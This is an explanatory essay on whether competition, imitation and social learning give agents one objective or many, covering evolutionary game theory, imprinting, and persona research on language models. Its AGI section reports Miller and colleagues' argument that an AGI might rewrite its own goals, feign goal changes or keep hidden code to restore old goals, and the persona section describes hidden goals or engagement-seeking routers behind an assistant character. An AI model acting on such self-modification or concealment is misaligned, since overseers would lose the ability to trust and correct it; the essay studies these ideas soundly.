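If agents can't see each other's preferences and meet at random, selection favours self-interested behaviour. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that under these conditions, stable populations play a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, in which no agent could raise its fitness by changing only its own behaviour. The agents may care about other things, but they act as if they cared only about fitness.

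It is less clear how much this would change if agents could see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that an outcome that is stable when preferences are hidden can become unstable if agents get a signal that fully reveals what the other wants, even very rarely. By contrast, Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who deviated alone would do worse, remains stable however often the signal arrives. Rare signals that fully reveal preferences may therefore affect stability more than constant signals that reveal very little.

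Self-interest also depends on random meetings. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep preferences hidden but let agents meet their own type more often than chance would predict, as relatives and neighbours do. They write π(x, y) for the fitness an agent gets when it does x and its partner does y. They find that selection favours a utility function of the form

u(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

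The first part is the agent's own success. The second is what it would get if its partner acted the same way, which resembles Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality.

Selection favours a κ equal to σ, the chance that a member of a very rare type meets another of its type. Suppose almost everyone does x and a rare mutant does y. The mutant meets an ordinary agent with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so its average fitness is (1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y). This is the utility function above with κ = σ. If the ordinary agents already maximise it, no mutant can do better by acting differently.

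Suppose the fruit sellers are siblings, for whom σ is 1/2. Partly moral siblings bring about 3.4 baskets each and earn 17.6. A selfish mutant would bring 4.1 baskets. Half the time its sibling would be partly moral, and the mutant would earn 18.3. The other half, its sibling would be selfish too, and they would earn 15.5 each. The mutant's average of 16.9 is below 17.6, so selfishness dies out.

Different social conditions can therefore push preferences in opposite directions. Visible preferences and random meetings make the sellers more aggressive than self-interest alone would make them, while hidden preferences and meetings between siblings make them more restrained. In their later review, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, Alger and Weibull (2019) conclude that selection favours self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed.

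The partly moral type does not always displace the selfish one. If an agent's fitness doesn't depend on what its partner does, both types behave identically. They can also do so in a social dilemma. Alger and Weibull give a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 7 and the cooperator gets 2. A partly moral agent always betrays if κ is below 1/4, always cooperates if κ is above 2/3, and cooperates some of the time if κ is in between. In a population where σ is 0.1, a selfish agent would act like a partly moral one, so selection wouldn't favor either.

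### One utility function by assumption

These theorems are strong evidence against the idea that competition produces agents who care only about their own success. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent has one objective or many, because each agent in the models starts with a single utility function and selection only affects which function spreads. An overconfident fruit seller, for example, still has one fixed objective, though it differs from fitness.

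Alger and Weibull's partly moral agent has a single objective because κ is a fixed weight, so it resembles the jay for which food always counts triple. Their description of the agent as "torn between selfishness and morality" makes it sound as if it has two drives.

The success of a utility function also does not show that animals have one. Alger and Weibull prove that selection on hidden preferences leads to the same behaviour as selection on programmed strategies, at least when the partly moral agent has a unique best response. A seller that brings 3.4 baskets out of habit, or because its greed and family loyalty happen to balance at that number, would be as fit as one that calculates it.

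The favoured preferences can even break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Alger and Weibull (2012) point this out in an earlier version of the same work, also titled *Homo Moralis*, noting that when the agent chooses at random between actions, its utility is not the average of the actions' utilities. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a sibling with κ = 1/2 cooperates two times in three. If its partner does the same, this mixture is worth about 4.56 to it, compared with 4.5 for always cooperating and 4.33 for always betraying. An expected-utility maximiser can never strictly prefer a random choice between two options to both options, because an average of two numbers can't exceed the higher one.

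Alger and Weibull deny that this makes the agent irrational, since it has a well-defined utility function over pairs of strategies. Treating "cooperate two times in three" as an outcome in its own right restores consistency. The formula also stays short and predicts behaviour in new games, so the agent has one objective. However, that objective does not assign expected utilities to the agent's possible actions.

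When an animal meets different partners, the same reasoning gives κ = 1/2 towards siblings and κ = 0 towards randomly met strangers. Selection could produce this behaviour with one rule, such as "weight the moral part by how likely the partner is to be of my type", or with two habits, one for nestmates and one for strangers. The two designs would work equally well as long as all nestmates were siblings and all strangers were not. An animal with the single rule would restrain itself towards a newcomer as soon as it learned that the newcomer was its sibling. An animal with two habits would treat an unrelated bird raised in its nest as a sibling, even if it could tell the difference. None of these theorems predicts which design will evolve, because both are equally fit in the situations where selection has acted.

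### Anger that the rest of the mind can't switch off

The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions can serve as commitments. He built on Thomas Schelling's point that someone visibly bound to a course of action can gain from being bound, even when the action looks harmful to them.

Suppose a thief takes food worth 2 units from a jay, and the jay would use up another 3 units chasing the thief without getting the food back. A jay that weighs only its own food supply will let the thief go. Thieves will learn this and return every day, so the jay will lose 2 units a day. A jay that flies into a rage and gives chase loses 5 units per theft, but thieves who have seen its temper may stay away. The jay is better off with the rage if it cuts thefts to fewer than two every five days.

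This is a reason for a drive to be partly independent of the animal's other motives. If the jay could calm down as soon as it saw that revenge was pointless, thieves would have nothing to fear. The threat works only if the jay's interest in food can't override its anger at that moment. Unlike the arguments about limited memory or faulty modules, this one applies only to an animal that lives among others, because the anger is useful only if it deters them.

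A defender of the single-objective view can answer that a fixed taste for revenge would have the same effect. A jay that valued chasing a thief at more than 3 units would always chase, and one utility function would describe its behavior. Heifetz and colleagues treat dispositions this way, as terms added to an agent's payoff, and mention Frank's account of emotions as a related idea.

Testing the jay after a delay could distinguish the two explanations. A jay with a fixed taste for revenge should still chase the thief an hour later if the chase would be just as easy and satisfying. If its anger has faded by then and it prefers to feed, its priorities depended on its state at the time. Redescribing the outcome as "revenge while angry" would not remove that dependence.

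Frank's argument also needs signals that are hard to fake. A jay that could look furious without ever chasing anyone would deter thieves with less effort. If many jays did this, thieves would stop taking angry displays seriously, even when the anger was real. Whether an emotion can work as a commitment therefore depends on how well other animals detect bluffing, which will differ between species and between emotions. Alger and Weibull leave bluffing out of their model by assuming that no one can mimic another type or choose a partner.

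### Relatives who matter to only half of an animal's genes

The evolutionary biologist David Haig has described a genetic source of inner conflict. An animal inherits one copy of most genes from its mother and one from its father. Some genes are imprinted, meaning that a copy's activity depends on which parent it came from, so selection can act differently on the two copies.

If a jay helps a half-sibling with the same mother but a different father, it might lose 1 unit of fitness while the half-sibling gains 3. A gene copy that the jay got from its mother has a 1/2 chance of also being in the half-sibling, so the expected gain through that copy is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, more than the loss of 1. A copy from the jay's father has no chance of being in the half-sibling through recent descent, so the expected gain through it is 0. Selection on genes active only when they come from the mother therefore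 favours helping, while selection on genes active only when they come from the father opposes it, however small the jay's loss.

A gene whose activity doesn't depend on its origin is equally likely to have come from either parent, so helping is worth 0.75 to it on average, which is less than 1. In Alger and Weibull's model, the appropriate degree of morality, κ, towards this half-sibling would be 1/2 for maternal genes, 0 for paternal genes and 1/4 for the rest, so no single value suits the whole genome.

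These genes gain from different outcomes, whereas Livnat and Pippenger's conflicting agents all serve one animal's fitness. The genes are an example of the genetic conflict that Spurrett raised against Sterelny. The argument depends on other animals, since the animal must have half-siblings with different fathers that it can help or neglect.

However, conflict between genes doesn't necessarily give an animal several objectives. Suppose maternal genes push towards helping with a strength of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and paternal genes push against it with a strength of 1. If the brain adds these, the total is −0.5 and the jay refuses. Genes whose effects didn't depend on which parent they came from would also make it refuse, because 0.75 is less than 1. Adding the two sides with equal weight always leads to the same decision as valuing the half-sibling at 1/4, so an observer would see one fixed weight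 on half-siblings and couldn't detect the conflict.

Competing drives would appear in behaviour only if the balance between maternal and paternal genes shifted with the situation. For example, maternal genes might have more influence over feeding in the nest, and paternal genes over fights outside it. The jay could then feed a half-sibling in one place and neglect it in the other, even if the cost and benefit were the same. Haig's argument allows for such arrangements, but we can't work out how common they are from relatedness alone. The argument also has no obvious counterpart for a neural network whose parameters are all adjusted to increase one reward.

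### Agents that rewrite their own goals

Selection takes generations to spread a bias, but an AI system that could edit its own goals might adopt one in a single step. An unbiased fruit seller, which cares only about earnings, would have good reason to change its goals this way, because visibly giving itself the bias of 3 would raise its earnings against an unbiased rival from 16 to 18.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AGI would have many opportunities to benefit from changing its utility function. They expect it to do so if it predicts better results by its current standards, cares how other agents treat it, and has a utility function that those agents can at least partly observe.

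This creates an exception to the rule that an agent with a goal will protect it. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI can sometimes serve its old goal better by changing the goal itself than by changing only its behaviour, because other agents respond to the goal.

In one example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, paying her no longer benefits the AGI. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AGI badly. If the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that it prefers paying to breaking its promise, Alice can trust it, and both are better off.

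The same method works for threats. Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 can probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. An AGI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone. Miller and colleagues admit that such a goal would be hard to write. A barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays is also demanding money, and an AGI that refused every such demand couldn't trade.

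Even a commitment to honesty can backfire. In another example, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it faces, it will raid only the surrounding fields. If the AGI is known to lie, its claims carry no information and the attacker always raids. If it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AGI loses 10 in a raid and 100 if the castle is destroyed. The honest AGI then loses 50 on average, compared with 10 for the one that can lie.

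Miller and colleagues use these examples to challenge the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. They accept that almost any such combination is possible in at least one environment, but reject the stronger claim that this holds in every environment. They argue that a more intelligent system among powerful rivals would find more reasons to revise its goal.

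For the question of one objective or many, the main effect is on whether the AGI's objective stays the same over time. The AGI still has one utility function at every moment, and even an alliance with another system need not change that. In an example from the paper, an AGI whose only goal is paperclips and another whose only goal is thumbtacks each adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to both. Each then has a single objective with two fixed weights, but neither meets the definition of a single-objective agent over its whole existence, because its utility function has changed.

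Such changes can also defeat the agent's purpose in making them. The two allies might later meet a stronger AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new half-and-half standard, a huge number of extra thumbtacks could make up for having no paperclips. If they agreed, the first AGI would then work against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have prevented this by allowing future changes only if they also served its original goal, but Miller and colleagues point out that allies will trust a new goal less if the old one still controls later changes.

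Other objections, some of which Miller and colleagues raise, suggest limits on how often an AGI would rewrite its goals. An AGI far more powerful than anyone else would have no need to please others. An agent that expects many future dealings can often rely on its reputation instead, although a system that can change its goals has less reputation to lose. The AGI would usually do best by convincing others that it had changed its goals when it hadn't. Others would know this and demand evidence that is hard to fake. They might also fear a hidden program that would later restore the old goal, and that fear would make even a sincere change less valuable.

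The AGI might also get the benefit without changing itself. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem applies to delegates too, so in almost every strategic encounter, an agent does better by sending a representative whose preferences differ from its own. An AGI that wanted paperclips could build a separate system that hated breaking promises and let it negotiate. The AGI would get the benefit and keep its own goal, provided that others could verify that it had no power to overrule the delegate. Where such delegation is easy to set up and verify, an AGI has much less reason to rewrite its own goal.

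Miller and colleagues imagine many AGIs that compete for scarce resources, share the same technology and die if they fall slightly behind. Each devotes a fraction p of its utility function to influencing other agents and the rest to its original goals. If a higher p always brings in more resources, each AGI has to keep raising it, and p approaches 1. The survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, which would be close to a desire for survival. Competition with other agents would then leave each AGI with something like a single objective in place of its original goals.

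That conclusion depends on the AGIs failing to agree to limit changes to their goals. They would do better if none could change, just as the fruit sellers all lose when everyone becomes biased. Changing a goal helps an AGI only if others can partly see its goals, which would make an agreement easier to enforce, although an AGI might still find a way to show a new goal to just one neighbour. Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. In one of their counterexamples, an aggressive AGI does well against a passive one, but two aggressive AGIs waste their resources fighting. The population then settles on a mixture of the two types, because each does worse as it becomes more common.

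## Disagreement over whether agents absorb the goals of those they imitate and predict

Rivals can change which goals survive in a population, or give an agent a reason to rewrite its own. But an agent can also learn from others. A young animal copies its elders, a child finds out what earns praise, and anyone who lives in a group has to predict what the others will do next. The learner could pick up goals in any of these ways, or it might pick up only habits or knowledge.

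### Copying whoever did better

Some economists have defended the assumption of rational agents by appealing to a cultural version of natural selection. They argue that people who copy those who succeed might end up acting like expected-utility maximisers, even if none of them calculates what to do. In *Proving Rationality*, Greenberg describes the economist Robert Sugden as highly critical of this defence.

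Sugden's own work with Robin Cubitt shows what can go wrong. Cubitt and Sugden (1998), in *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation*, modelled a population whose members repeatedly choose between gambles. Luck alone determines the results, so other agents matter only as examples to copy. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth (2002), in *A Comment on "The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation"*, set out the mechanism. An agent compares its latest result with that of another agent picked at random, then either keeps its own option or switches to the other's. The chance of switching depends only on the two results. The net flow of agents from option q to option p is

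ψ(p, q) = Σ pⱼqₖψ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here pⱼ is the chance that p gives result xⱼ, and qₖ is the chance that q gives xₖ. ψ(xⱼ, xₖ) measures how much more likely an agent with xₖ is to switch after seeing xⱼ than an agent with xⱼ is to switch after seeing xₖ.

Suppose jays can feed in three places, each with three equally likely results.

| Place | Berries found on a visit |
|---|---|
| Clearing | 2, 4 or 9 |
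| Edge | 1, 6 or 8 |
| Thicket | 3, 5 or 7 |

Suppose jays forage in a clearing, at its edge and in a thicket, and each place yields 5 berries on average. A jay always copies a bird that found more than it did, and otherwise stays put. A bird in the clearing finds more than a bird at the edge in five of the nine possible pairings of their yields, so on balance birds move from the edge to the clearing. By the same count, they move from the thicket to the edge and from the clearing to the thicket. The preferences that copying produces are therefore circular, so no utility function over the three places fits them.

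This copying rule can also spread a worse option. If one place always gives 5 berries and another gives 6 two times in three and otherwise nothing, the second averages only 4. But its visitors find more berries than the first place's visitors in two comparisons out of three, so copying leads the others there too.

If the chance of copying is instead proportional to the number of extra berries, the net flow between two places depends on the difference in their averages, so the place with a steady 5 berries wins and the three-way circle disappears. More generally, if the chance is proportional to the difference in some quantity u, the net flow is proportional to the difference in expected u, and copying selects expected-utility maximisers.

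Cubitt and Sugden find that, in general, when there are two options, imitation selects behaviour consistent with a kind of preference found in regret theory, where the appeal of a result depends on what the alternative would have given. These preferences satisfy transitivity and independence only if the copying rule meets certain conditions. With three or more options, the population tends towards a maximally preferred option if one exists, and otherwise may never settle.

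Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth noticed that this process is mathematically identical to the replicator dynamics, a standard equation for natural selection, applied to a zero-sum game. In the jay example, the numbers of jays at the three places keep circling around an even split. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth add that one can still describe the copiers as if they were maximising expected utility, where an option's utility is how well it compares with what the population is currently doing. While most jays feed at the edge, the clearing has the highest utility, and once most have moved to the clearing, the thicket does. These preferences satisfy the axioms at every moment, but they keep changing unless the population settles, so a copier described this way is not a single-objective agent.

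*Unbeatable Imitation* finds that rivals often can't punish such inconsistency. It studies agents that copy whichever player did best in symmetric two-player games, and shows that even a very clever opponent can turn such an agent into a money pump only if the relative payoffs have the circular structure of rock-scissors-paper. Competition between two sellers who choose how much to bring to market, as in the fruit example, doesn't have that structure, so exploitation would put little pressure on copiers there to become more consistent.

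The larger limitation is that agents in Cubitt and Sugden's model copy options, not goals. Suppose a young jay copies an elder that visits a stump because it has hidden food there. If the elder moves the food while the young jay watches, the young jay will go to the new place if it has absorbed the elder's goal, but will keep going to the stump if it has copied only the action. The theorem describes which habits spread, and those habits need not fit one utility function. It does not establish whether any individual has taken on another's aims.

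### Learning what an audience approves of

Approval can more directly shape what a learner wants, because it works as a reward. In posts from 2025 on social drives, Steven Byrnes argues that people have an innate "approval reward", which responds to the thought that others think well of them. An imagined reaction can trigger it too, which would explain why people take pride in things nobody has seen.

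The learning rule from the juice example shows how such a reward could make behaviour depend on the audience. A girl tells a joke at the dinner table and her friends laugh, which gives her a reward of 2. If all the weights start at 0, the step size is 1 and she expected no reward, the weights for "table" and "friends" both rise to 1. She then tells a joke at the same table to her grandmother, whose disapproval counts as a reward of −2. The weight for "table" falls to 0.46 and the weight for "grandmother" to −0.54. She will now joke 81% of the time with her friends and 48% of the time with her grandmother. If they all come to dinner together, the weights for "friends" and "grandmother" partly cancel, and she jokes 72% of the time.

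Someone who favours the single-objective view can reply that the girl wants one thing, approval, and has learned what each person approves of. New information would help separate the explanations, as with the actor in the white coat. If approval was her goal, she would start joking as soon as she learned that her grandmother now loves jokes. If the scolding had made keeping quiet a habit, she would hesitate at first. Watching her when she is alone would be less informative, because on Byrnes's account she may be imagining an audience.

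Even if the desire for approval is a single goal, it guides behavior alongside hunger, fear and people's other innate drives. It therefore seems more likely to add to those drives than to replace them, and different audiences may split it further.

An audience might also favour drives that people don't recognise as their own. The forum post *Compromising with Compulsion*, which describes itself as highly speculative, imagines Bob, who belongs to a group of pacifist farmers on an island where raiders also live. The farmers reward sincere pacifists, but Bob will need to know how to fight if the raiders come. He could train in secret and lie about it, but people are often bad at lying. If he instead has an occasional urge to fight that he can't control and sincerely regrets, he gets the practice and can still honestly call himself a pacifist.

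Like Frank's argument about anger, this argument works only if other people are good at detecting insincerity. The post bases its picture of competing drives on the lamprey, a fish-like animal whose brain has several subsystems that compete to control behaviour. Its writer knows of no definitive evidence that this model applies to humans.

Culture could also have the opposite effect, producing behaviour that looks as if it serves one long-term goal. A young farmer may store grain every autumn because respected adults do. Families that stored grain did better, so more people admired and copied them. The farmer appears to be planning for the winter, but he may store grain only because generations of copying made it the custom. On this view, much of what looks like a general ability to pursue goals is a large collection of separate routines that people learn from each other.

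The farmer would then resemble a single-objective agent only in the conditions that shaped the routine. If they moved somewhere with fresh food all year, a farmer who plans would soon stop storing grain, while one who follows a routine would continue until his new neighbours stopped admiring him for it. Both could behave identically at home, so a life that looks organised around one goal is weak evidence that the person has a single goal.

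### Predicting other agents by modelling their goals

An agent may also have to represent other agents' goals to predict what they will do. *Selection processes for subagents* suggests that these representations could end up steering the agent itself, and calls the process "ecology internalization".

Suppose a jay lives with five others and has to predict where each will feed. If there are 100 kinds of situation, memorising every bird's choice takes 500 entries. If each bird's choices follow from a weight for food and a weight for safety, the jay can store ten weights and use one procedure to predict every bird's choices.

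Knowing other agents' goals saves an observer more effort when those agents are also predicting each other. Kidd imagines two agents that cooperate when resources are plentiful and work against each other when they are scarce. An observer that knows both agents' goals can check how plentiful resources are, then search for a pair of actions from which neither agent would gain by deviating. The same search works in situations the observer has never seen.

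So far the jay has only become better at prediction. In the next step, its brain also uses these models to choose its own actions. If the models of five neighbours all influence the choice, the jay may behave as if a committee governed it. The committee's members would resemble particular individuals or types that the jay had lived with, so this route requires other agents.

The weak point in the argument for absorption is the step from representing a goal to being motivated by it. A chess player knows that her opponent wants to checkmate her, and she uses this knowledge to prevent it. Likewise, a jay that models a hawk's hunger should use the model to avoid being eaten. Kidd lists as an open question when models of other agents, built for prediction, become part of the system that evaluates or decides.

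A brain that uses the same circuits to plan for itself and to predict others might absorb their goals, because it has to keep track of whose goal it is working with and may sometimes fail. The harm depends on whose goal it absorbs. A jay that adopted a hawk's aims would die, while one that occasionally acted on a flockmate's wish to find food might lose very little. Selection should therefore be better at keeping out the goals of enemies than those of companions, which would leave the animal with drives that are rather similar to one another. No experiment described here shows that this happens in animals.

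### Many voices in one line of reasoning

Predicting is closer to acting for a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, because its predictions are also its output. If it continues a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, the man's ambition shapes what it writes. Language models learn from text by a great many people, so if modelling many agents produces competing drives, they are a good place to look for them.

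Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for something like this in reasoning models, which are rewarded in training for working through a problem in writing before answering. They collected the written reasoning of six models on 8,262 problems and used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to count conflicts between perspectives. Expressions of disagreement or correction, such as "Wait, that can't be right", counted as conflicts. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, the share of texts containing conflict was 29 percentage points higher for the reasoning model QwQ-32B than for an ordinary chat model built from the same base model.

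Gemini also divided each text among the perspectives it detected. When DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, had to rewrite a sentence about hatred and fire, Gemini found seven perspectives. One suggested stylistic alternatives, and another objected when those alternatives added ideas that weren't in the original.

To check this method, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. The check shows that Gemini can separate people who really are different, but not that it would find only one perspective in the notes of a single student who writes "that can't be right" as she corrects her sums.

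Kim and colleagues then intervened on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into 32,768 patterns, called features, and picked one that tends to be active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. They strengthened or suppressed it while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In one such puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

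| Change to the feature | Correct answers | Change in conflicts per text | Change in checks of a result per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | 54.8% | +1.1 | +5.8 |
| None | 27.1% | – | – |
| Suppressed | 23.8% | −1.3 | −2.3 |

Strengthening the feature doubled the model's accuracy, which is a large effect for a change to one feature. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features also raised accuracy, by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening randomly chosen features of other kinds. This is good evidence that conversational patterns affect how well the model reasons.

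The experiment is weaker evidence that conflict causes the gain in accuracy. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy by 27.7 points, while suppressing it lowered accuracy by only 3.3, even though suppression removed slightly more conflict than strengthening added. Checking changed much more when the feature was strengthened than when it was suppressed, which fits the accuracy results better, though not proportionally. The intervention changed surprise, conflict and checking together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

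Conflict also appeared in training that did not reward it. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle, with 90% of the reward for correct answers and 10% for correct formatting. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and conflicts became more frequent. By step 120, Gemini detected two personas that referred to themselves as "we". Reconciliation between perspectives hardly increased, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the approaches competed instead of combining.

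In another comparison, they trained models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then began reward training. After 40 steps, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 28% for the one trained on monologues. For Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, the figures were about 40% and 18% by step 150. A Qwen model that skipped the first stage eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues. No other agents took part in the reward training, so if the voices have a social origin, it must be the human text that the networks had learned from earlier.

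These voices mostly disagree about how to solve a problem. A correct answer earns the same reward whichever voice proposed it, much as Kidd's planners for fighting and fleeing both serve survival. The sentence-rewriting example comes closer to a conflict of goals, since vivid wording and faithfulness to the original are different aims. But it doesn't show either voice pursuing its aim at the expense of the answer, as a competing subagent would. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the text records a simulated group or one mind simulating a group.

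### One character selected from many

Companies that build AI assistants usually add a training stage, called post-training, that rewards helpful answers and discourages harmful ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the network has learned to simulate. They call this character "the Assistant".

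Narrow training can have broad effects. For example, a language model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests may also start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues use their model to explain this, suggesting that each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would give that response.

Suppose a network gives 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful helper, 5% to its being malicious and 5% to its being careless. If these characters would write insecure code unprompted with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 20%, training on one example of such code changes the network's estimates to about 20%, 57% and 23%. If the user had asked for insecure code and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the estimates wouldn't change. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the broader misbehaviour.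 Marks and colleagues think the evidence doesn't support a strict version of this account, in which training only updates probabilities.

Studies of networks' internal activity also support the idea of selection. Researchers found a feature in the language model GPT-4o that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a pattern that tracks how closely a model's current character resembles the Assistant. The pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find features left over from earlier training easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

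Even if training selects one character, that character can have many drives. A network that models the Assistant on people may give it a person's mixture of motives. *A Case for Model Persona Research* loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, which need not share a common scale. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* identifies patterns of activity that control individual character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, instructions and examples within a conversation can all strengthen or weaken traits such as flattery. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from its usual character. This dependence on context seems to fit shard theory better than it fits one fixed utility function.

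The selected character may be inconsistent even within a single answer. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first reasoned that the equation was correct, then answered that it was incorrect, and finally apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues guess that the network combined two incompatible expectations: that the Assistant is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks.

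They are also unsure whether anything in the system besides the character has goals. On the "operating-system" view, the network just runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character. On the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant to serve them. The "router" view falls between these two: training has added a simple mechanism for choosing between characters.

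A router could make a system with one objective look as if it had many. Suppose post-training rewards keeping users engaged, and the network learns to switch to another character whenever a user seems bored. The switching would consistently promote engagement even if none of the characters cared about it, so an observer who studied each character separately would miss the objective. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be fairly unsophisticated and perhaps to fail in situations unlike those in its training.

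In one test by Marks and colleagues, the network had to continue a user's message rather than the Assistant's reply. The user said they would give the Assistant a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while the version without post-training usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text outside its own replies. This is weak evidence that a preference carries over to a new kind of situation, as a single objective would, though it concerns only ten tasks. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle where the goals lie.

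Some researchers give two reasons to expect a network's goals to remain in the character it simulates. First, post-training may mostly draw out what the network can already do. Second, reusing a character is simpler than building a new source of goals, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for many purposes. But networks trained from scratch on chess or Go learn to play to win without human examples, so goals don't have to come from simulated people. Much more post-training, especially on tasks unlike anything humans do, might add goals that no character in the training text had.

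### Behaviour as the completion of a pattern

Joel Leibo and colleagues' 2024 theory of appropriateness explains behaviour as the completion of socially appropriate patterns, without needing drives or a utility function that ranks outcomes. On this account, a woman at a funeral lowers her voice because that is how a mourner's behaviour normally continues, somewhat as a language model continues a sentence.

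The account readily explains why behavior changes with the audience. The girl who jokes with her friends but not with her grandmother is completing two different patterns, and the young farmer who stores grain is completing a third. On this account, an AI assistant may also be continuing text the way an assistant usually would, even if the network has no goal that the text serves.

Obstacles might help to separate completing a pattern from pursuing a goal. If the woman wants to comfort the widow and arrives too late for the funeral, she should look for another way to do it, even an unusual one. If she is only completing a pattern, she should do whatever latecomers normally do. But "a loyal friend who doesn't give up" is also a familiar pattern. If any behaviour can count as completing some pattern, the theory rules nothing out, like a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent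 does. Researchers could avoid this by writing down a community's patterns in advance, then checking whether they predict a person's choices better than her own history of rewards does.

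## Disagreement over whether competing drives merge into one objective

AI safety researchers disagree about whether an agent's competing drives would eventually merge into one objective, and one researcher has argued both sides. If two drives repeatedly interfere with each other, a fixed rule for settling their conflicts might satisfy both better. An agent that always followed such a rule could have a single objective.

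### A committee in which every member has a veto

John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), imagined a committee that changes its pizza only if both members agree. One member always wants pepperoni, and the other always wants mushrooms. The committee will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. But it won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza, or the reverse.

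This committee has incomplete preferences. If it considered the two toppings equally good, a cent would be enough to make it switch, but the member who would lose a favourite topping would refuse the cent.

A trader can't exploit the committee the way they could exploit an agent with circular preferences. Each exchange the committee accepts leaves at least one member better off and neither worse off, so no series of exchanges can return the committee to its first pizza with less money. Wentworth shows more generally that, given a finite set of options, any preferences without a cycle match those of some committee of utility maximisers who must all agree. Pressure from rivals that exploit inconsistency is therefore no reason to expect a single objective instead of a committee.

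Committees can also represent preferences that depend on history. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other, so the committee needs no preference between them. The same method made Maurice's circular preferences about Rome and mountaineering consistent, and it has the same weakness, which is that with enough splitting a committee can fit any behaviour.

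Wentworth suggested that humans behave roughly like such a committee. He would bet that if researchers could one day read a person's preferences from a complete brain scan, they would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than one.

### A deal that completes the preferences

Wentworth changed his mind after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that committee members can make deals. Wentworth and David Lorell explain the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using an example of two pizza eaters.

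| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Two agents both prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. No utility function fits their joint preferences. If it gave equal values to options the pair can't rank, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, even though both agents prefer pepperoni.

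Suppose John and David have an equal chance of receiving mushroom or anchovy, and can then make one swap. They can exchange mushroom for anchovy, which John would veto, or anchovy for pepperoni, which David would veto.

| Pizza they receive | Pizza they eat with vetoes | Pizza they eat if both waive their vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Mushroom (John 2, David 1) | Anchovy (John 1, David 3) |
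| Anchovy | Anchovy (John 1, David 3) | Pepperoni (John 3, David 2) |
| Average | John 1.5, David 2 | John 2, David 2.5 |

Both do better on average if they agree in advance to waive their vetoes. They still eat anchovy half the time, but the other half they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. The deal also completes their preferences. The pair now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and a single utility function can represent that order.

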